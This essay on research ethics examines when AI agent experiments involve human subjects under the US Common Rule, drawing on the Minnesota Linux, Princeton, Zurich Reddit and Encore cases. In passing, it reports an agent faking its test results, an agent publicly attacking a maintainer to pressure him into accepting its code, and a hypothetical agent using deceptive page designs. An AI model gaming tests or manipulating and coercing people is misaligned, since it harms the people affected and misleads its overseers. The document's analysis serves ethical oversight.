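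A study needs to meet only one of the exemption's criteria. According to the University of Pittsburgh's *Exempt Criteria 45 CFR 46.104(d)(4)*, they include:

- the identifiable private information is publicly available;
- the investigator records the information in a way that does not readily reveal the subjects' identities, does not contact them and will not re-identify them;
- the study uses identifiable health information in certain ways that the federal health-privacy rules already regulate.

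The regulators probably did not have leaks in mind when they wrote about information that is both private and publicly available. A leaked customer database would seem to fit, since the customers expected privacy and anybody can download it. However, *FAQs from Applicants*, an archived federal page for grant applicants, explains that the corresponding words in the older rule were for public sources such as census data.

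The timing of de-identification also matters. If the company removes every identifying detail before the team receives the emails, the team has no human subjects. If the team receives the names and records the emails without them, it has human subjects but may qualify for the exemption. The agent could learn from identical files in both cases. *Institutional Review Board Approval*, a chapter by Rahimzadeh, Jaffe and Spector-Bagdady in an online textbook on clinical trials, does not distinguish the two cases when it describes trials that use de-identified data as "exempt from IRB review".

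SACHRP thought this exemption could cover much AI research and saw that as a problem. The regulatory approach behind it predates the widespread use of AI and very large datasets, so research can comply with the rule without adequately protecting people. The committee also expected that even studies outside the exemption would usually count as minimal risk, go through expedited review and qualify for a waiver of consent. Someone whose emails train an agent may therefore get less protection from being a human subject than the term suggests.

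### Paid annotators and graders

Crowdworkers are a harder case. Researchers pay them through online platforms to do small tasks, such as labeling examples, writing test questions and grading a system's answers. The researchers communicate with them and use what they send back, which seems to satisfy the contact route. Kaushik and colleagues argue that many crowdworkers are still not human subjects, because the information they provide is not about them.

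Their examples show where they draw the line. In one study, some workers wrote five questions about a passage for $0.15 each, while others earned an extra $0.15 for every question that fooled an AI model. The researchers analyzed how the two arrangements affected what people wrote, so the workers were human subjects. Workers were also human subjects in a study that had them write seven truths and seven lies and then related patterns of deception to age and gender. But when workers label parts of speech to train a model, the study is about the model. The researchers may hold information about the workers, for instance to pay them, but they don't analyze it.

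The argument for leaving these labelers out relies on symmetry:

1. How to classify a task depends on the task, not on who does it.
2. Researchers sometimes do the same labeling themselves. One team paid crowdworkers to highlight the evidence for a label in a text, for example, while another team did its own highlighting.
3. So the researchers and the crowdworkers are either all human subjects or all part of the research team.
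4. Researchers who label their own data are not experimenting on themselves. They are making materials for a study.
5. If producing useful information through contact were enough, every member of every research team would be a human subject, which is absurd.
6. So the crowdworkers are part of the team.

The first premise is the most questionable. A crowdworker earns little, has no say in the design and may have to do unpleasant work. One team, for example, hired people to provoke a chatbot into unsafe replies. These differences could matter even if the task is the same. Kaushik and colleagues reply that such workers should be protected by employment and workplace rules rather than by human-subject status. They seem to read the definition correctly, but their answer helps the workers only if those other rules actually protect them.

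The same distinction applies to agent experiments. A programmer paid to check whether an agent's code runs properly is helping measure the agent. If the researchers are studying whether confident explanations fool the programmer into approving bad code, they are collecting information about the programmer, who is then a human subject. Programmers who attempt the benchmark to set a human baseline are probably subjects too, because their performance is part of the result. Either of these last two studies might still be exempt.

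Kaushik and colleagues also found a loophole. Some teams collect text from crowdworkers, use it only to train models, and release it with anonymous worker numbers. Another team later used such datasets to study the workers, and trained models to predict which worker had written a given text. The first teams had contact with the workers but did not analyze information about them, while the later team analyzed that information without contacting the workers or knowing their identities. Possibly none of these teams needed review, although a single team doing both parts would have.

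They propose adding "releases" to the contact route, so that it covers an investigator who uses, studies, analyzes or releases the information. This change would not apply to a team that splits its work into two studies and releases nothing. For such cases, they suggest that boards look at a whole portfolio of related studies, though they admit that machine-learning researchers often choose their questions only after getting the data.

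Kaushik and colleagues cite a count of 703 crowdsourcing papers at the leading language-processing conferences from 2015 to 2020, of which only 14 mentioned a board's review or an exemption. Many of the others may have had no human subjects, so their silence does not show that they broke the rule.

The machine-learning conference NeurIPS now has authors fill in a checklist, which *Affective AI Safety* (2026) reproduces. One item covers risks to study participants and IRB approval, and authors may answer "N/A" only if the paper involves neither crowdsourcing nor research with human subjects. Authors reporting a contained agent experiment can truthfully answer "N/A", but not if they used crowdworkers as graders, even if the Common Rule would not count those workers as subjects.

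### The researchers who watch the agent

The researchers are the only people left to consider. They read the agent's logs, discuss them with each other and use what they notice. By the argument about research teams, this does not make them subjects, because the information is about the agent. For example, the Darwin Gödel Machine team learned about an agent's behavior when it discovered that the agent had faked its test results.

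That would change if the team studied its own vigilance, for example by planting fake logs among real ones and measuring how often each colleague noticed. The team would then be manipulating its colleagues' environment for research purposes and analyzing information about them, so those colleagues would be human subjects even though they also worked on the project.

### Variants of the same experiment

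The table applies the definition to versions of a self-modifying coding agent, assuming in each case that the Common Rule otherwise covers the project.

| Variant | Status | What decides it |
|---|---|---|
| The agent rewrites its code and is tested on public GitHub problems | No human subjects | The agent is not a living individual, and the reports are not private |
| The same, but the researchers believe the agent may be conscious | No human subjects | "Living individual" |
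| The agent learns from private emails that reached the team with no identifying details | No human subjects | The information is not identifiable to the investigators |
| The team receives named emails and records them without identities | Human subjects, but possibly exempt | Identifiable private information, then the secondary-use exemption |
| Paid programmers check whether the agent's code works | Probably no human subjects, though boards differ | "About whom" |
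| The team studies how often the agent fools those programmers | Human subjects, but possibly exempt | Information about the programmers, obtained through contact and analyzed |

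## When an agent contacts or influences people

A contained agent experiment has no human subjects partly because nobody outside the laboratory takes part. If the same agent has an email account, it may write to a living person. Under the contact route, that person becomes a human subject if the agent's message counts as contact by an investigator and the researchers use, study or analyze what they learn about the person. Whether the message counts as contact is fairly easy to settle, and most disputes have been over what the researchers were studying.

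### Does an agent stand in for the investigator?

The rule's definition of interaction includes contact "between investigator and subject". An agent's email doesn't clearly fit this wording, because the researchers may not have written it, read it or known who would receive it.

One reading is that the agent is the investigator's instrument. Researchers already communicate with people through mailed and online questionnaires, and an agent is more capable software, so any message it sends for the experiment comes from the investigator. The opposite reading is that no investigator communicated with anyone. The agent chose the recipient and the words, and a program is not an investigator, so a member of the public only exchanged messages with a machine.

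Existing practice supports the instrument reading. In HHS's text of the rule, one exemption covers research that includes only certain "interactions", such as surveys, and it does not exclude surveys that people complete on a website with no researcher present. By the same logic, an automated call that asks voters to press a key is a survey, even though no researcher is on the line. Another exemption gives playing an online game, which is run by software, as an example of an intervention. At OHRP's 2024 workshop, Craig Lipset of the Decentralized Trials & Research Alliance said that bots can already help with screening, consent and support in clinical trials. It would be strange if a trial's participants stopped counting as human subjects because a bot had taken over the conversations.

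The definition does not require the investigator to compose each sentence. When human interviewers improvise, the investigator who hired them still obtains information through their conversations. The same reasoning can apply to an agent, though a defender of the no-investigator reading could object that an agent chooses what to say, while survey software presents prewritten questions. The comparison with interviewers is weaker when an agent does something its researchers never intended, and unplanned contact raises separate problems.

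A board that did not regard the agent as the researchers' instrument would still have to consider intervention, because the definition of "intervention" does not specify who must do the manipulating. If an agent sends some people flattering messages and others alarming ones so that researchers can compare the responses, the researchers are manipulating those people's environment, whether or not the messages count as communication.

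The no-investigator reading would also let researchers avoid review of almost any survey by having an agent conduct it. Truthdig's *Autonomous AI Agents Have an Ethics Problem*, an essay by a bioethicist, calls a similar danger "responsibility laundering", in which people blame an agent for what happened under their authority. The essay argues against legal personhood for agents, but the worry applies equally well here.

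### One agent, four studies

Anyone can read open-source code and offer changes to it. A project's maintainers, many of them volunteers, decide which changes to accept. Suppose a university laboratory that follows the Common Rule builds an agent to find bugs in open-source software. The agent emails 100 maintainers, describing a bug in each one's project and offering a fix. If each spends 20 minutes on the email, the experiment takes about 33 hours of the maintainers' time.

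Whether the maintainers are human subjects depends on what the laboratory does next:

- (a) *It records only whether the agent finished its task*, which was to find a real bug and report it accurately to the right address. The maintainers are not subjects, because the information is about the agent.
- (b) *It also analyzes how the maintainers replied*, including how quickly, how politely and whether they suspected a machine had written to them. The maintainers are subjects, because the laboratory is studying information about them that it got by communicating with them. Removing their names from the spreadsheet would not change this.
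- (c) *It varies the messages to see which ones persuade.* Half the maintainers get a courteous note, and half get a warning that their delay is putting users in danger. They are subjects, and more plainly than in (b), because the laboratory is manipulating what they experience as well as studying how they respond.
- (d) *It keeps the replies but never studies them.* The maintainers are not subjects under the contact route, because storing information is not using, studying or analyzing it.

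Version (d) could still involve a human subject, because under the private-information route an investigator only has to *obtain* identifiable private information about someone. For example, a maintainer might reply privately that she cannot look at the bug because she is having chemotherapy. A strict board could count her as a subject once the researchers had that email, even if they never looked at it again. A reply on a public mailing list would not have the same effect.

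The answer for version (a) depends on how the laboratory defines the task. If the agent finishes only when a maintainer accepts its fix, the success rate also records what 100 people decided. A board could still treat these as decisions about software rather than information about people, but that raises the dispute over "about whom" again.

If the agent is the investigator's instrument when it writes, it presumably is when it reads too. An agent that notices a maintainer is impatient and shortens its next message has used information about her, and the definition includes the word "uses". A sensible limit would be to count a use only if it helps the researchers learn something, beyond helping the agent complete its task. The rule does not state this limit, though, and the limit would be hard to apply to an agent that built a profile of each maintainer to find out what would sway her.

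Suppose the agent sends identical emails in versions (a), (b) and (d). The maintainers lose the same amount of time in each, and if a proposed fix contains a dangerous mistake, they face the same risk of accepting it. Yet they are subjects in (b) and possibly not in (a) or (d), because the definition depends on what the researchers obtain and study, not on the harm the maintainers might suffer.

### The University of Minnesota's "hypocrite commits"

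In August 2020, researchers at the University of Minnesota tested whether someone could slip security flaws into Linux, the widely used open-source operating system, by disguising them as small repairs. They called these "hypocrite commits" (a commit is a recorded change to a project's code). Their contact with maintainers closely resembles the example above, although no AI agent was involved.

*Clarifications on the "hypocrite commit" work (FAQ)* (Wu and Lu, 2020) describes the design. Wu and Lu began with 138 earlier patches that had introduced bugs and worked out why reviewers had missed them. They then searched Linux for "immature vulnerabilities", flaws that would become dangerous if one missing condition were present. They chose three, and for each they found a real minor bug whose repair could supply that condition. The resulting patches, each less than five lines long, fixed the minor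 bug and completed the vulnerability.

The researchers emailed these patches to the Linux community from accounts that hid who they were. They said that when a maintainer replied that a patch looked good, they immediately pointed out the flaw, asked the maintainer not to apply the patch and supplied a correct version. None of the buggy code entered Linux.

The researchers had not consulted their university's IRB beforehand because, they said, they did not think the work was human research. According to IEEE S&P (2021), the computer security conference that accepted their paper, objections began when they posted the abstract on Twitter that November. Linderud, Torres-Arias and two other security specialists complained in a letter to the conference, *Ethics concerns about paper accepted for publication*, that the team had experimented on open-source developers with no sign of IRB approval.

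The conference's chairs asked the researchers to take the matter to their review board, which determined that the study was not human subjects research. Wu and Lu agreed, saying they were studying issues in the patching process rather than individual behavior, had collected no personal information and had written to a community rather than to individuals. They also mislabeled the board's finding as an "exempt letter".

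The process argument works well when someone only explains an organization's procedures, like the school administrator who is asked about a bullying policy. It works less well here, because Linux's review process consists largely of people reading code, and the experiment depended on whether they would notice a hidden flaw. If a team studies how often an agent fools programmers into approving bad code, the programmers are human subjects. The same seems true when the researchers write the bad code themselves. Wu and Lu presented their study as something like version (a), but it was closer to (b), and their own description makes the board's finding look doubtful.

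The board may not have had an accurate description of the experiment. IEEE S&P's program committee later examined the documents and concluded that the researchers had given the board too little detail. The committee also admitted that the conference had been wrong to seek a determination after the work was done.

The affair grew much larger in April 2021, when the same group submitted patches from another project. The University of Minnesota's *Statement from Computer Science & Engineering confirming Linux Technical Advisory Board findings* (2021) describes these as well-meant but superfluous and poor. Linux's administrators, now suspicious of anything from the group, banned the whole university from contributing. According to LWN's *The TAB report on the UMN affair* (2021), Linux's advisory board then reviewed all the known earlier patches that its developers had accepted from the study's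 researchers. One reader counted 85 developers whom the board thanked for that work. Most of the work the study caused therefore probably fell to people who had never received one of its emails.

The researchers withdrew the paper on April 26. In their letter, Wu and Lu (2021) admitted that they had conducted research on the Linux community "without obtaining appropriate consent and approval" and said they should have involved its leaders beforehand. They did not say that the board had misread the definition.

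The conference's committee could not agree on whether the work was human subjects research, but it agreed that the study violated the 2012 Menlo Report's guidelines. These adapt the Belmont principles to information technology research and extend concern to people who are affected without being direct subjects. The committee thought a simulated open-source project would have given equal or better results with much less potential for harm. It also doubted the study's results, because the maintainers had rejected all three buggy patches, though not necessarily because of the hidden flaws. The experiment was therefore weak evidence that such patches could be accepted. The conference set up a standing ethics committee that can reject a paper even when a university board has cleared it.

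The people involved still disagreed about what boards are for. In Times Higher Education's *Minnesota seeks rethink on computing ethics after Linux sting* (2021), Greg Kroah-Hartman, a leading Linux maintainer, said he had been "researched on" and was unhappy to learn of it afterwards. TechRadar's *Linux Foundation demands action from university found meddling with kernel* quotes a letter in which a Linux Foundation executive wrote that the developers "are not test subjects". But Michael Oakes, Minnesota's incoming interim vice-president for research, who had led IRBs for 20 years, thought it misguided to apply IRB processes to computer science experiments. He agreed that the team should have asked Linux for permission, and wanted the university department to provide the oversight.

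Oakes has a point about expertise, since few boards can judge whether a patch will endanger a computer. But his objection is a better argument for adding reviewers than for leaving boards out.

### Princeton's emails about privacy law

Later in 2021, a team from Princeton University and Radboud University in the Netherlands studied how websites complied with the European Union's General Data Protection Regulation and the California Consumer Privacy Act. Both laws give people rights over the data companies hold about them. The team wanted to know how websites handled requests, whether they extended the rights to people living elsewhere, and how they checked who was asking.

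Princeton University's *Princeton-Radboud Study on Privacy Law Implementation* (2021) describes how a team selected websites from a list of popular sites and from datasets of sites that track users. An automated system guessed each site's address for privacy requests and rated its confidence in the guess. It sent nothing if confidence was low, a message describing the study if confidence was higher, and one or several emails that appeared to come from ordinary users if confidence was highest. Sites in this last group were left unaware of the study.

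Princeton's IRB received an application detailing the methods and determined that the study was not human subjects research. The university explains that the study focused on websites' policies and practices, and that the emails did not ask for personally identifiable information.

Some recipients took the emails for security risks or legal threats. Boing Boing's *Princeton study tricked small websites into thinking they could be sued* (2021) quotes the privacy lawyer Jeff Kosseff, who wrote that even he would have needed to do some research to answer the questions, and that many businesses would need to pay outside lawyers to reply. He wrote that the businesses had no idea they were in a study and just wanted to avoid a letter from California's attorney general.

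The team stopped sending the emails on December 15. Three days later Jonathan Mayer, the principal investigator, apologized and took responsibility. The team then sent a follow-up message that identified the study and advised recipients to disregard the earlier email. The team deleted all the responses on December 31, and Mayer promised to write up the episode as a case study in research ethics.

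Princeton's determination is easier to defend than Minnesota's. Whether a company accepts requests from people outside California is a fact about the company, and any informed employee should give the same answer, while noticing a hidden flaw depends much more on the individual maintainer. Princeton's determination would be hardest to defend for websites run by one person, where the site's practice may be only what its owner decides at the time.

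A machine chose the addresses and sent the emails, but Princeton did not rely on this in its explanation. If "no investigator communicated" were a standard reason for finding that a study has no human subjects, it would have been an obvious one to mention.

Even if Princeton's board read the definition correctly, people who feared legal trouble and may have paid for advice went without the rule's protection.

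### The University of Zurich's comments on Reddit

In the third experiment, a University of Zurich team used AI to write to people on r/changemyview, a Reddit forum with 3.8 million users where people post an opinion and invite others to argue against it. The team wanted to know how well a large language model could change the posters' minds.

The experiment with AI-generated comments on Reddit ran from November 2024 to March 2025 (Willison, 2025, *Unauthorized Experiment on CMV Involving AI-generated Comments*). *Reddit slams ‘unethical experiment’ that deployed secret AI bots in forum* (Ho, 2025) reports that the team tried to launch 34 accounts, 21 of which were soon hidden from other users. The other 13 posted about 1,700 comments. One account posed as a rape victim and another as a Black man who opposed Black Lives Matter. *Experiment using AI-generated posts on Reddit draws fire for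 ethics concerns* (Retraction Watch, 2025) also mentions a trauma counselor persona.

The researchers said they had written none of the comments themselves but had checked each one by hand to make sure it was not harmful. They concealed the AI, arguing that people who know they are in an experiment do not behave as they would with a real manipulator. They told the moderators only after collecting the data. According to The Decoder's *Researchers used AI to manipulate Reddit users, scrapped study after backlash*, the moderators also complained that the team had begun tailoring its arguments to individual users without returning for another ethics review.

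A faculty ethics committee had considered the project in advance. It warned that the study would be exceptionally challenging and advised the team to inform participants as much as possible and fully comply with the platform's rules. The forum banned undisclosed AI comments, so the team broke those rules from the start. A university spokeswoman told Ho that the committee's assessments were only recommendations, but the researchers claimed that the committee had approved their approach.

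The moderators filed a complaint. The university formally warned the principal investigator but at first defended publication, arguing that the project had yielded important insights and the risks were minimal. Casey Fiesler, an information scientist at the University of Colorado, told her followers that deceiving people in online communities was not "low risk" and that it had caused harm. Reddit's chief legal officer announced formal legal demands. The researchers eventually decided not to publish. Research Live's *Researchers used Reddit to conduct undisclosed AI-based study* reports that they apologized and permanently stopped using the data. The university's committee planned stricter reviews and prior coordination with online communities.

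This study matches version (c), but with more sensitive messages. The Common Rule would not bind a Swiss team without American funding or another federal connection. If the rule had covered the study, the people whose opinions the AI challenged would clearly have been human subjects. They were living individuals, and the team communicated with them, manipulated what they read, and analyzed whether they changed their minds. Their use of usernames instead of real names would not have mattered, as with an anonymous survey.

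The researchers' manual checks also make it hard to argue that no investigator was involved, because someone on the team read and approved every comment before the recipient saw it.

Unlike the Zurich committee, an American board could have refused the study, and university officials could not have overruled it. The rule also requires boards to have procedures for reviewing proposed changes before investigators make them. If the moderators' account is right, the switch to personalized arguments should have gone back to the board.

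### Agents that put pressure on maintainers

In two cases from 2026, agents went much further than sending an unwelcome bug report. Both are useful to consider as if they had happened at a federally funded American university.

Scott Shambaugh is a volunteer maintainer of Matplotlib, a programming library for drawing charts. Truthdig recounts that he rejected a code contribution from an AI agent running on the OpenClaw platform. The agent researched him and published a personal attack on its own blog, portraying a routine technical decision as prejudice and trying to shame him into accepting the code. The person responsible for the agent later contacted Shambaugh anonymously and said it had acted on its own with little oversight.

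Suppose a university had run this agent in a federally funded experiment to measure how often it could get its code accepted. If the team recorded only the number of accepted contributions, it would have a strong argument that Shambaugh was not a human subject, even though the agent publicly attacked him. The agent also gathered information about him, but material from public web pages is not private information.

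The same blog post could be part of a study in which he is a subject. If the team had saved his response to the attack and analyzed whether public shaming made him more willing to compromise, he would be a subject because the team would be studying his behavior. He would also be one if the team had told some agents to shame maintainers and others to accept rejection politely, and then compared the maintainers' decisions.

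In a related case in July 2026, an agent put pressure on a real maintainer during runs by the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced AI models. If an American university carried out such runs, the maintainer would be a human subject if the university graded the maintainer's replies for signs of giving in, but probably not if it examined only the agent's conduct.

This gives teams a perverse incentive to avoid asking how the pressure affected the person. A careful team would want to know and might ask afterwards, but if it asks for research purposes and analyzes the answer, it acquires a human subject and needs to deal with a review board. It may stay outside the rule if it never asks. Following up only to apologize or help would not bring the team under the rule, because the purpose is not research.

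### Consent, waiver and the exemption for harmless interventions

If the maintainers are human subjects and the study is not exempt, the researchers must by default get their informed consent before they take part. The researchers must tell them that the work is research and explain its purpose, duration, procedures and reasonably foreseeable risks. They must also make clear that taking part is voluntary and that anyone can stop without penalty. When appropriate, they must warn that there may be risks nobody can yet foresee, which is relevant here because an agent's next message is hard to predict.

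Full disclosure would spoil many of these studies, because a maintainer who knows that an email is a test of persuasion will read it differently. Researchers therefore have reason to look for an exemption.

The exemption for "benign behavioral interventions" does not cover version (c), even though a polite email is brief and painless, because the exemption applies only to adults who "prospectively" agree to both the intervention and the collection of information. A stranger does not agree to be in a study by opening or answering an unexpected email. The researchers must also have no reason to think that people will find the intervention offensive or embarrassing, so an experiment in which an agent publicly shames people would fail that condition too.

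The exemption allows some deception if people agree in advance to be misled about the study's nature or purposes, or left unaware of them. A laboratory could invite maintainers to join a study of software communication, tell them that it would mislead them about its purpose, and have the agent send its variations only to those who signed up. The study would be somewhat less realistic, because volunteers may be more alert or more helpful than other maintainers. The Zurich and Minnesota teams could not have used this exemption, because the people they approached had not agreed to take part.

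The separate exemption for surveys and interviews does not require prior agreement in the same way, so a study whose agent only asked maintainers how they review code might qualify. The exemption would not cover version (c), because it applies to research that includes only the listed interactions and observation of public behavior. Zurich's team could not have relied on the forum being public either, because it did more than observe what people were already doing there.

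That leaves a waiver. Under 46.116(f), a board may waive consent only if it finds and documents all of the following:

1. The research involves no more than minimal risk to the subjects.
2. The researchers could not practicably carry it out without the waiver.
3. If it uses identifiable private information, they could not practicably use that information in a form that hides people's identities.
4. The waiver will not adversely affect the subjects' rights and welfare.
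5. Whenever appropriate, the subjects will receive additional pertinent information afterwards.

A review board might approve a mild form of version (c). If the agent sends accurate bug reports in two courteous styles, each maintainer loses a few minutes and gains a working fix. Telling maintainers about the study beforehand could invalidate the comparison. The laboratory can remove names from the results and explain the study when it ends. A reasonable board could also refuse on the grounds that the laboratory has no right to take volunteers' time, but the burdens it would have to weigh are fairly small.

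Minnesota's experiment would have been harder to approve. The researchers planned to disclose each flaw quickly, which limited the danger, and warning every reviewer in advance would have undermined the test. But they could have asked Linux's leaders alone for permission. Under the Common Rule, consent must come from the subject or the subject's legally authorized representative, so permission from the head of a software project would not have counted as consent. It could still have helped persuade a board that the study respected the maintainers' rights.

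The minimal-risk requirement would have been the main obstacle for the Zurich experiment. The university thought the risks were minimal, and people do encounter strangers online who lie about themselves. But a board would have had to decide whether arguing about a sincerely held opinion with a machine posing as a rape victim is an ordinary risk of daily life. It might well have found that the false identities posed a greater risk than that, especially to any users who had survived sexual assault.

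The researchers would have had a better case on practicability. Retraction Watch notes that OpenAI had tested its models' persuasiveness on a downloaded copy of the same forum, without approaching its users. That method is safer, but it cannot measure whether people who are unaware of an experiment change their minds in a live exchange. A board that thinks this question is worth answering could accept that asking for consent would prevent the study from answering it. The moderators' statement that they would have refused does not help the researchers, because the likelihood of refusal alone does not make consent impracticable.

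A self-modifying agent adds a problem that none of the three universities faced. A board approves a particular plan, and investigators must follow it until the board has reviewed any changes. An agent that rewrites its own approach after every rejection could change the plan several times in an afternoon. Instead of approving a script, the board should probably set limits on whom the agent may contact, how often and what it may claim, and specify when a researcher must stop it. A new approach within those limits would count as part of the approved study, but researchers would need fresh approval before the agent could switch from courteous reminders to personal attacks.

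## When an agent acts on computer systems that people use

An agent can affect people without writing to them. It might change a live website, overload a server that a hospital relies on, or publish a package of code that other people's software downloads and installs. None of these actions by itself makes anyone a human subject, because the definition also requires information about a living person. Researchers would get such information if they changed a system and studied how its users responded, or if the agent copied someone's private files into the experiment's records.

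### Harm without information

Suppose a university laboratory lets a self-modifying agent run a clinic's appointment website and scores each version by how many hours the site stays up. One version breaks the site for a day, so 2,000 patients cannot book appointments, and some of them see a doctor later than they should have. The laboratory records 24 hours of server downtime but obtains no information about any living individual. The patients are therefore non-subjects, living people who bear a study's risks without meeting the definition of a human subject.

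OHRP's *Review of Third-Party Research Risk* (2021) records a workshop about such people. Daniel Nelson, a former director of the Environmental Protection Agency's human research office, gave the example of scientists who fit air monitors to diesel tractors and collect no data about the farmers driving them. He said that if the real subject of interest is the tractor and the air around it, the study involves a human but has no human subjects. The clinic's patients are in the same position as the farmers.

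In Nelson's next example, students carry backpacks with air monitors that track their location. He left open whether that is enough to make the students human subjects. It probably is if the researchers know whose location they are recording, because where a student goes is a fact about the student. Similarly, an agent's log of failed pages is only about the website, but it includes information about patients if it also records which patient was trying to book which kind of appointment.

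The size of the harm does not affect whether the people harmed count as research subjects. Nir Eyal, a bioethicist at Rutgers University, reminded the workshop that nuclear weapons tests had exposed nearly 125,000 residents of French Polynesia to excessive radiation, and that none of them were research subjects.

### When changing a system is an intervention

Manipulating a person's environment for research purposes counts as an intervention. The Social Security Administration's copy of the rule does not define "environment", but elsewhere it gives playing an online game as an example of a harmless intervention, so the word presumably covers what appears on a person's screen. A narrower reading could limit it to physical surroundings, such as the lighting in a room.

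Even if "environment" is read broadly, an intervention makes someone a human subject only if the investigator also obtains and uses information about that person. If every shared system is part of its users' environment, a researcher who upgrades a campus network has manipulated the environment of everyone on campus. But if the researcher measures only the network's speed, the study has no human subjects.

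The words "for research purposes" exclude some accidents, such as the clinic's website breaking, because nobody broke it to learn something. One could argue that the whole deployment was for research, including the failures, since the laboratory wanted to see what the agent would do. That argument has some force when the agent's failures are the topic of the study, but even then the patients aren't subjects unless the laboratory gathers information about them.

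The answer usually depends on what the laboratory measures, and with a self-modifying agent the scoring formula may determine it. Suppose the laboratory scores the clinic's agent by completed bookings instead of uptime. To raise its score, the agent tries different page layouts and keeps the ones that lead more patients to book. It might hide the cancel button or add a false warning that appointments are running out. The agent is in effect running a behavioral experiment on the patients, even if nobody on the team planned one.

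A board could find human subjects here, because the score summarizes how people responded to a manipulated environment and the contact route does not require identifying information. The laboratory could answer that it has only a total, which is about the website. That answer is weak if the software records each visit separately, because the total then summarizes what individual patients did.

### The Encore study

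Computer scientists ran into these problems well before AI agents did. The Encore project aimed to map internet censorship through the browsers of people who did not know they were helping. *Encore* (Burnett and Feamster, 2014) explains that measuring censorship requires continual tests from many places, and that earlier systems had been deployed only briefly and on a small scale.

The researchers asked website owners to add a small piece of code to their pages. When someone visited a page, the code made the visitor's browser request material from another site that might be blocked, then report to the researchers whether the request had succeeded. Visitors could not see this unless they inspected the page's source. According to a summary by Lantern, which makes software for getting around censorship, the team collected 141,626 measurements from 88,260 internet addresses in 170 countries between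 May 2014 and January 2015, with as few as 17 participating websites.

The danger was that a visitor's browser would make the visitor appear to be looking for banned material. Someone in a repressive country might have to explain to the police a request they had never knowingly made.

The researchers consulted their IRB before they launched the project. According to Matthew Salganik's textbook *Bit by Bit*, the board turned down the review on the grounds that Encore fell outside the Common Rule's definition of research with human subjects. The team later limited its tests to Facebook, Twitter and YouTube. Browsers routinely contact those sites. For example, any page with a Facebook "Like" button triggers a request to Facebook. One more request would therefore be less likely to stand out.

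In 2015 the program committee of SIGCOMM, a leading conference on computer networks, accepted *Encore* (Burnett and Feamster, 2015) but attached a statement to the top of the paper. The committee praised the technical work and called the paper ethically controversial. It blamed much of the controversy on the lack of widely accepted ethical rules for experiments that measure censorship. Salganik adds that the committee was concerned about the lack of informed consent. According to Lantern, two of the committee's main objections were that users might face repercussions in countries without due process and that most people living under censorship would be unlikely to agree to the tests.

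The study's best-known critics, Narayanan and Zevenbergen, did not dispute the board's reading of the rule. They concluded in *No Encore for Encore?* that the project did not yet meet the standard definition of having human subjects and that it produced significant benefits. But they asked whether researchers should be allowed to secretly alter how other people's devices behave to gather data. According to Lantern's summary of the paper, they thought Encore complied with US law, partly because visitors could opt out, but might not comply with the law in every country where a browser ran the test.

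The board was probably right about the definition, because each test produced a fact about a network, namely whether a site was reachable from it. The researchers did run code in visitors' browsers for research purposes, though, which looks like a manipulation of the visitors' environment. Whether the visitors' internet addresses were identifiable private information is a harder question. *Ethical Considerations for Web based Censorship Measurement* (Narayanan, 2015) describes how the researchers inferred visitors' locations from these addresses. An address often leads only to a household or an office, and usually only the internet provider can readily tell whose it is. If the researchers had also kept a list of the pages each address visited, they would have been much closer to having identifiable private information.

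If an agent ran tests from strangers' computers, the Common Rule would not count the strangers as human subjects as long as the results were only about networks. The strangers would still face any risk the tests created.

### Judging research by its potential for harm

*The Menlo Report* (2012) had offered guidelines for three years when SIGCOMM's committee complained that networking researchers had no widely accepted ones. The report adapts the Belmont principles, and a security conference later used it to criticize the Minnesota study of Linux's reviewers. According to Tene and Polonetsky's *Beyond IRBs* (2021), it came out of workshops that the Department of Homeland Security (DHS) commissioned. DHS's *Submission for Review and Comment* (2011) invited the public to comment on a draft, including on how ethics should apply to human subjects in this field.

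The report extends respect for persons to people whom a study affects without targeting them. Under its version of beneficence, researchers should identify and reduce possible harms. It adds a fourth principle, respect for law and public interest, which covers legal compliance and openness about methods.

A related idea is to require ethical review when research could harm people, rather than when it has human subjects. Encore would need review under this test because it could get its visitors into trouble. So would the clinic experiment, even if the laboratory recorded only uptime. The test also fits the reason for having reviewers. In the Menlo Report's companion document, *Applying Ethical Principles to Information and Communication Technology Research*, Dittrich, Kenneally and Bailey (2013) point out that competitive pressure to publish, win grants and get tenure can conflict with ethical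 considerations. Researchers face that pressure whether or not their work involves anyone who meets the definition of a human subject.

The main difficulty is agreeing on what counts as harm. Tene and Polonetsky describe a constant dispute about data research between minimalists, who count only financial loss as a privacy harm, and maximalists, who regard any collection of data as an offense against dignity. A minimalist reviewer would approve nearly everything and a maximalist almost nothing. The test also needs a threshold for how likely and how serious the harm must be, because almost any software could eventually harm someone. An advantage of the present definition is that an investigator can often apply it in a few minutes.

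The Menlo Report also has no legal force. The Electronic Privacy Information Center, an advocacy group, raised this objection in its comments on the draft, urging DHS to follow existing federal privacy laws instead of adopting unenforceable principles that gave individuals few rights (EPIC, 2012). Encore is some evidence for that view, since the community didn't regard any of the guidelines as settled even though they were available.

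When an agent runs on a live system, it is better to ask what harm it could do than whether the study collects data about people. An agent that deletes a database does the same damage whether or not anyone learns who used the database. Asking about potential harm would also require a reviewer to consider how the agent might get out of its test environment. Under the Common Rule's definition, the reviewer could stop after finding that the planned data contained nothing about people.

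### When an agent copies private files

Suppose the clinic's agent, looking for the cause of a crash, opens a folder of appointment requests. Each request contains a patient's name and the reason for the visit, and 40 of them end up in the agent's log. The requests are identifiable private information, but the laboratory never wanted them and may not know it has them. The private-information route applies if an investigator "obtains" such information, so whether the patients are human subjects under this route depends on what "obtains" means.

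The argument for counting the patients as subjects starts with the text of the definition, under which obtaining identifiable private information is enough. If "obtains" covered only information that an investigator later studied, it would add nothing to the verbs that follow it. The agent is also the laboratory's instrument, so the laboratory possesses whatever the agent copies onto its computers. And the patients lose some privacy as soon as strangers hold their records, whatever the strangers intended.

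At OHRP's workshop, David Lounsbury of the Albert Einstein College of Medicine suggested that a third party is a research subject if the information collected is private and the investigator can readily identify the person. The 40 patients meet both conditions, so they would count as subjects under this test too, regardless of what the investigator intended.

But the word "obtained" suggests getting something on purpose. People don't normally say that they "obtained" a letter that the mail carrier delivered to them by mistake. The definition also refers to an investigator "conducting research", which suggests that the obtaining has to be part of the research, and HHS's guidance on coded data describes obtaining information *for research purposes*. Lounsbury's test doesn't settle the matter, because it applies to information "collected", and the dispute is over whether the laboratory collected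 the appointment requests.

The broad reading also has odd results. Under it, a chemist who receives a misaddressed email about a colleague's divorce would have a human subject. The rule requires approval before research begins, which makes little sense for information that nobody expected to receive. One of Nelson's examples also fits the narrow reading. In it, researchers put wide-angle cameras in the dining rooms of assisted living facilities to study residents with dementia. Nelson listed the visitors and staff who might be affected as third parties rather than subjects, although the cameras could film them too. The comparison is imperfect because people in a shared dining room can expect less privacy than patients who write to a clinic.

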